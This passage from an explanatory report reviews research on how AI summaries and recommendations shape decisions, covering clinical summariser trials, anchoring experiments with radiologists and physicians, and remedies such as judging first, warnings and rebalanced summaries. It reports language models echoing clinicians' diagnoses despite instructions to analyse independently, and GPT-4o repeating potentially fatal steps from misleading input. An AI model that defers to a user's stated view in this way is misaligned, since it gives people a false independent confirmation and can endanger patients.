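Scout met the standard on all three measures and seems to have made the work more complete. The graders had chosen the patients' records themselves and knew them well, so they were well placed to notice omissions. This is some of the best evidence that a summarising tool can save time without lowering quality.

But an average can hide rare, serious mistakes. If a tool reduced the accuracy score from 10 to 0 in one case out of 50 and changed nothing else, the average would fall by only 0.2 points, well within the margin, but a hospital might still refuse to use it. The researchers call for further study of omission and commission errors, which their averages don't separate.

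The researchers also tried using a second language model to check Scout's claims against the record. In five outputs they examined by hand, the second model had marked 17 of 187 claims as unsupported, but 11 of those 17 were in the record. Some of the real errors came from old notes that later notes contradicted. A doctor could follow the link to such a note, find that it matched Scout's claim, and still be wrong about the patient.

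### Trials that measure workload

Most studies of these tools in use do not measure decisions. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, a pilot with 22 volunteer clinicians at NYU Langone, measured how long they spent reviewing charts and what they thought of the tool. Veeva's *AI tool to reduce clinician documentation burden* describes a randomised trial of a summariser called Evidently, whose aim, according to the title, is to reduce the work of documentation. The studies of AI note-taking software in the review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* mainly measure outcomes such as task load, exhaustion and burnout.

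The main outcome of the UCLA trial, which has 284 clinicians, is also self-reported workload. The clinicians know whether they have the tool, so their hopes for it could affect their answers. According to Tundra Space's *An Evaluation of Epic EHR AI Outpatient Chart Summarization*, the trial began on 23 February 2026 and was due to finish in May. A later copy of its registration on Syfrah still lists it as active after its planned finish, and results do not seem to have been published as of early October 2026.

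Workload is worth measuring, since overworked doctors also make mistakes. It is also much cheaper to measure than decision quality. Suppose that doctors miss something serious in 1% of visits, and that summaries raise this to 1.2% (both figures are invented). A common rule of thumb gives the number of visits needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

visits per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / difference²

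Here p is the average rate, 0.011, and the difference is 0.002, so each group needs about 43,500 visits. The true number would be higher, because visits to the same doctor tend to resemble each other. If each of the 142 clinicians in one of UCLA's groups saw ten patients a day for 64 working days, the group would have about 91,000 visits, which might be enough. But someone would have to review the charts to find out what the doctors had missed, and at ten minutes each, even 43,500 charts would take more than 7,000 hours.

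Researchers could reduce this work by choosing one decision with a clear standard. For example, they could count how often an abnormal test result led to the recommended follow-up within 30 days. The record system could do most of the counting, and any follow-up missed because a summary left out the abnormal result would lower the rate.

### Purchases and contracts

Field evidence on decision quality outside medicine looks thin. The field experiments described earlier measured clicks, hotels explored, dealer appointments and car sales, but not whether people chose well. A traveller who explores more hotels may still book a bad one, and a fall in car sales could mean that some buyers avoided a mistake. The experiments with sport utility vehicles and theme parks had correct answers, but the participants were doing set tasks and had nothing of their own at stake.

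Businesses could test how summaries affect the quality of decisions. A travel site could show summaries to a random half of its users and compare how the two groups rate their stays. A shop could do the same and compare how many products each group returns. These measures are imperfect, since travellers can't rate hotels they didn't visit, but they don't depend on what the summary said.

The supplier committee has a harder problem because it sees bills only from the supplier it chose. One contract can't show whether the summary helped. A large organisation could use summaries for a random half of its contracts and compare average cost, as a percentage of budget, between the two halves. If costs typically vary by 10% of the budget and summaries change the average by 1%, the same rule of thumb gives 16 × (10/1)², or 1,600 contracts in each half. Few organisations sign that many comparable contracts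 in a year, so a purchasing department could use a summariser for a long time without learning whether it makes choices better or worse.

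## What reduces the effects

A purchasing department that can't measure whether summaries improve its choices has to rely on outside experiments to decide how to use them. Researchers have tried changing when people see an AI's output, its format, the warnings attached to it, and how the model writes it. Most of these experiments used recommendations rather than summaries. The attempts to correct the text did use summaries, but nobody tested the corrected versions on readers.

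A remedy can reduce the AI's influence without improving decisions. A person who ignores every recommendation avoids the AI's errors but also loses the benefit of its correct advice. A good remedy has to help people follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer may reduce its pull on them. Any disagreement between the two then gives them a reason to look again.

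*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of making a diagnosis before seeing AI output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI gave its confidence that each finding was present, and a red triangle flagged every finding at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight made their diagnoses first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

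Radiologists who saw the AI output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgement before seeing it. This difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.07). The red triangles, which appeared on findings once the AI's confidence reached 60%, allow a sharper test of anchoring. A finding with a confidence of 61% is barely more likely to be present than one with 59%, and the radiologists could see both numbers, so the triangle added almost no information. Yet among those who saw the output from the start, the share of findings reported jumped by an estimated 24 percentage points at the 60% threshold.

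The jump was 11 points among radiologists who judged the X-rays before seeing the flags. They rarely changed an answer afterward, so much of their jump probably came from the particular X-rays in the sample. The other group's extra 13 points are hard to explain as reasonable trust, although some radiologists may have assumed that the developers had a good reason for choosing 60%. The flags mainly influenced judgements about findings that don't need immediate care. For critical findings, the two groups agreed with the flags about equally often.

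When radiologists made their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, the AI influenced them less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The table gives their accuracy on the findings that experts are least likely to dispute.

| Radiologists | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's output from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

At face value, judging first lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time (2 / (2 + 4)), and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The threshold is very rough because differences this small could be due to chance, but it fits the overall accuracy of 91% in the first group and 90% in the second.

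The radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that disagreed with its flags, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They also found its advice less useful than the other group did. Judging first didn't take noticeably longer, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. They tested 70 American physicians in December 2024 and January 2025, using the same written cases and scoring as Goh's 2024 trial and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them. For both groups,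 the system could also compare the physician's diagnoses with its own, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| The same physicians' answers before they saw the AI's analysis | 75% |

The difference between the two orders was 3.0 points and could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

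This doesn't show that anchoring is harmless, because the AI alone averaged 87% and the researchers planted no errors in its output. When an adviser is much better than the person it advises, following it more closely will almost always raise that person's score. Testing whether judging first protects physicians from bad advice would require a trial with planted errors, like the one in Pakistan, that varies whether physicians judge before or after seeing the AI's advice.

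The physicians who answered first revised their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of about 146 cases and fell in 12. This difference may be because the AI gave the physicians reasons and criticised their diagnoses, while the radiologists got only a number and a triangle. But as in Goh's video study, some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case again.

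Answering first took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant.

Judging the suppliers first could take much longer when the AI output is a summary. A committee member would have to read at least part of the file before opening the summary, and reading all of it takes 80 minutes. A quicker option would be to copy the suppliers' names from the contents page and write down what the contract requires before opening the summary. This would not protect the member from overrating B, but it would show that D is missing. Placing the summary lower on the page takes even less effort, though in Xu's experiment with search pages this changed the summary's effect only slightly.

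### When the model copies the person

If people make their own judgement first and the model is then given it, that judgement may influence the model's output. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but after reading the transcripts they suspected that it wasn't doing so.

To check whether the model anchored on physicians' answers, Everett and colleagues compared 58 of its analyses with the diagnoses that physicians had made on their own. In half of the analyses, the model had already received the physician's answers. Its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of those analyses, compared with 3% of the others. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covers only two of the six patients, but the difference in diagnoses, 14 of 29 analyses compared with 1 of 29, is too large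 to dismiss. It suggests that the model anchored on the physicians.

A second opinion is misleading if it copies the first. A physician who suspects pneumonia has good reason to be more confident when a colleague independently suggests it too. If the colleague is only repeating the physician's view, the agreement adds no evidence, but the physician may feel just as reassured.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined how models copy a clinician's diagnoses, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model analysed a case alone and then again with a clinician's reasoning, and was told both times to do its own analysis. The models listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs without the clinician's reasoning and 93.5% of runs with it.

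The copying helps when the clinician is right. With an expert's list, which always contained the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when working alone. With a list that lacked it, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. The effects varied widely between models. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points with the misleading list, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, hardly changed.

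The misleading input also recommended some harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that other clinicians had judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues then ran each model 20 times and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, the share of potentially fatal steps repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. This method requires 20 runs for every case and could discard a good suggestion that the model makes only occasionally.

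Lopez and colleagues also found that telling a model the clinician was uncertain helped it recover accuracy lost to misleading input. A simpler precaution is to get the model's analysis before giving it anyone's opinion. A committee member can do this by asking for a summary of the file without adding "I'm leaning towards B". Leaving out such a remark is easy, but these experiments tested diagnoses and next steps, so they don't show how much the remark would change a summary.

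### Showing the reasoning or a list of alternatives

A system can also give people more information for judging its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a scan and a short description. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation; a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each; or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

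| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning appears to have worked best, and Spitzer and colleagues argue that it lets radiologists check how the model reached its answer. But radiologists given this format also received better advice, because GPT-4's leading diagnosis was correct for 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and for only 13 when it wrote a list.

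The researchers tried to separate the two effects by looking only at patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. For these patients, radiologists were correct 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with a single diagnosis and 78% without AI. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the patients for whom AI support made the most difference. In another of their analyses, which included all the patients and adjusted for whether the output was correct, step-by-step reasoning did have an advantage. With only 20 patients, it is hard to be sure how much of the 12.2 points came from the format.

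Radiologists seem to have resisted GPT-4's errors better when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it listed possible diagnoses. They gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in about 30% of cases with the reasoning, compared with at least 63% when the wrong diagnosis was first on the list. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in the two formats, and some of those in the lists may have been more convincing.

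Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of alternatives can itself narrow what people consider. They cite research on "fault trees", which are diagrams of a problem's possible causes. This research suggests that people are less likely to notice what is missing when a diagram has more branches. Similarly, a reader given five diagnoses may assume they are the only reasonable ones.

One patient in the experiment was a 59-year-old woman with tumours in her liver and a painful mass behind an eye that had been blind for years. She had melanoma of the eye. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning reached that diagnosis, but its list of five possible diagnoses left it out. A radiologist who chose only from the list would have been wrong. The experiment didn't record which diagnoses radiologists considered, so it can't show how often this happened.

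A complete list avoids this problem. The supplier file covers four suppliers, so a summary that names all four leaves none out. Even then, people may not compare the options fairly. In the flight-planning experiment, some pilots looked at another kind of route and still accepted the computer's poor suggestion.

Showing the reasoning also takes more of the reader's time. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, three times as long as the single diagnoses. They might not help with a summary that omits D, because the reasoning about B can be sound without mentioning D.

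### Delays, warnings and prompts to reflect

Explanations help only if people read them critically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely do. Checking each explanation takes effort, so people decide whether to follow the AI based on their general impression of how good it is. Even a wrong explanation can then increase trust merely by being there.

An experiment with 199 online workers tested three designs meant to make people think harder. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design showed the AI's suggestion only when the participant clicked for it, another showed it after a 30-second wait, and the third showed it after the participant had made an initial decision.

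The three designs significantly reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion and its explanation immediately. But participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better without the AI.

Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An office worker who has to wait 30 seconds for every summary may well switch to a tool without a delay. The designs mainly helped people who were already inclined to think hard, so the people who most need help may benefit least. Buçinca and colleagues measured overreliance but not the range of options people examined. The flight planners explored least with the version that gave them a route only when asked, so a button that reveals advice on request may not prevent narrowing.

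Warnings burden people less than a forced delay does, but people can easily ignore a warning that appears on everything. In Skitka's simulator, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction and made no detectable difference. In a 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning that varied by case. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the six.

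One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. A second group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

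This is encouraging, because the earlier trial in Pakistan had shown how much planted errors can lower the scores of physicians with AI training. But the traffic light indicates which recommendations to doubt, so the physicians had extra information as well as a warning. Because the traffic light and the general accuracy figure were added together, the trial can't show whether the figure had any effect on its own.

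The traffic light also depends on the accuracy of the models behind it. Other models may easily spot an error that researchers have planted but share one that a model makes naturally. The light could then be green for a wrong recommendation, and a physician might check it less carefully than if there were no light. To rate a summary this way, the models would need to read the whole file and check the summary for omissions as well as errors. When Gao's team had a second model check Scout's claims against patient records, most of the claims it marked as unsupported were actually in the record.

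A chatbot could instead encourage people to examine their own thinking. The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to policy and business problems, tested this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The study gave 3,793 British and American adults scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases. One group had no chatbot, a second could open one, a third had to use one that gave advice, and a fourth had to use one that helped them reflect without giving answers.

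One scenario tested anchoring directly. Participants said whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was above or below a figure presented as random, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the true number. In another scenario, people were inclined to keep a worse meeting room because they had already paid for it. In a third, they were inclined to abandon the better route to an airport after one unlucky journey.

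| Bias | Measure | No chatbot | Chatbot that gave advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Difference in median estimates after the high and low numbers | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Money already spent | Extra share who kept the worse room after paying more for it | 29 points | 16 points |
| One bad result | Extra share who chose the worse route after the better one went badly | 32 points | 10 points |

Dividing the anchoring results by the gap between the two numbers (49,900) gives an index of 0.48 without the chatbot, almost exactly the usual figure for people, and 0.04 with it. The index probably fell because a language model can easily supply the true answer, about 9,900, and not because the chatbot taught anyone to resist anchors. Someone who knows the answer doesn't need to start from a random number. Similarly, a committee member who looks up B's real cost in the file can ignore a wrong figure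 in the summary.

The chatbot that only encouraged reflection didn't significantly reduce the effect of money already spent, and it reduced the effect of a bad result less than the chatbot that gave advice did. It did make people more consistent in a pair of moral dilemmas. When BIT took the chatbots away and gave everyone two similar scenarios, the groups showed no significant differences in bias, so any benefit seems to have lasted only while people had the chatbots.

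Chatbot advice also created a new bias. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive one that included print, and half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the higher price. The decoy made the more expensive online and print subscription more popular among people who received advice, but not among people without a chatbot. In BIT's tests, the model could correctly explain that the decoy pushes people towards that subscription, and then call it the most logical choice.

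The dropout rate also differed between groups. It was 6% among participants without a chatbot, 30% among those who had to use the advice-giving chatbot, and 35% among those who had to use the reflective one. The people who stayed may have been more patient or careful, so the groups were no longer fully comparable. Dropout probably can't explain such a large fall in anchoring, but the smaller differences BIT found are less certain.

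### Correcting the summary itself

All of these remedies require the reader to do something, but correcting the summary itself would not. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to improve what language models write, including some for summaries and some for fact-checking. The methods for summaries were meant to cover the whole source more evenly, put less emphasis on its opening and preserve its tone.

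The table shows results for five of the methods, using Llama-3-8B on product reviews. Coverage is the average similarity between the summary and each third of the review, so higher is better. Lower is better in the other two columns.

| Method | Coverage | Opening favoured | Tone changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarise each third separately, at equal length | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
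| Adjust the randomness of the model's word choice | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Tell the model not to leave anything out or change the tone | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

Every method improved coverage but also made the summaries favour the opening more often. Both can happen because a summary can resemble all three parts of a review more closely and still resemble the first part most. Even giving each third of the review equal space more than doubled the opening score. The increase may be due as much to the score, which depends on small differences in similarity, as to the summaries.

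The best method reduced changes in tone by only 0.9 percentage points, or about nine reviews in 1,000, which is well within the likely error of the program that labelled the tone. The method works by discouraging negative words, so it might keep the tone of a mixed review from turning negative, but it could also soften a justified warning about a supplier's late deliveries.

Telling the model to be unbiased had mixed results. On product reviews, it more than tripled the share of summaries that favoured the opening and slightly increased changes of tone. On interviews, it reduced changes of tone from 21.9% to 21.0%. Everett's model also failed to follow an explicit instruction to work independently. An organisation therefore can't assume that an instruction in the prompt will solve the problem, and should check the summaries. However, current models may follow such instructions better than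 the older ones in Alessa's tests.

Summarising each part separately is still a useful idea for the committee, because the file divides naturally by supplier. Someone could ask for a summary of equal length for each supplier instead of cutting the file into thirds. The model would then have to write about D, wherever D came in the file. The drawback is that a supplier that clearly fails to meet the contract's requirements will take up lines that a stronger candidate could have used.

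### The supplier summary, rewritten

The original page was mostly praise for B, with one line about C and nothing about D. A rewritten page might look like this (the details are invented):

| Supplier | Pages in the file | Cost over the contract | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–10 | 10.3 million | Two weeks. 94% on time last year, 93% the year before. |
| B | 11–20 | 10.0 million | B says two weeks, but a customer says four (page 17). 98% on time last year, 80% the year before. The customer calls its deliveries "acceptable". |
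| C | 21–30 | 9.8 million | Six weeks. The contract requires two. |
| D | 31–40 | 9.7 million | Two weeks. Several late deliveries in its first year, none since. |

*Left out: insurance terms, staff qualifications and detailed price tables.*

It still fits easily on one page, and a member can now see that D is the cheapest and that B's record is uneven. Little evidence supports the individual changes.

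| Change | Purpose | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Similar space for every supplier | Prevents the summary from hiding D | Alessa and colleagues improved coverage by giving each third of a text equal space, but didn't test the result on readers. |
| Figures for both years and the customer's own word | Prevents a change of tone | General instructions to preserve the tone had little effect on the summaries. None of these experiments tested this change on readers. |
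| The conflict over B's delivery time | Shows where to check | Everett and colleagues showed physicians where they and the AI disagreed, but both groups could see this, so the trial can't isolate its effect. |
| Page numbers | Makes checking quicker | Verma's physicians and Duke's staff had links to the original records, but neither experiment compared summaries with and without links. |
| A list of what the summary leaves out | Tells readers what else is in the file | None of these experiments tested it. |

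Page numbers help only if members use them, and people clicked a source cited in Google's overviews on about 1% of visits. A page number next to the conflict over B's delivery time may work better than a link after every sentence because it gives members a specific reason to look, but this is a guess.

The list of what the summary leaves out may itself be incomplete, because the same model wrote the summary and may overlook the same things again. The committee can use the contents page instead, but a doctor has no such list for a patient's notes.

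The new page could also create a new anchor. Members may focus on the cost column and choose D because its 9.7 is the lowest number, without asking what its late deliveries in the first year cost its customers. But they can at least see from the summary that D exists and that its record is on pages 31 to 40, which take about 20 minutes to read.
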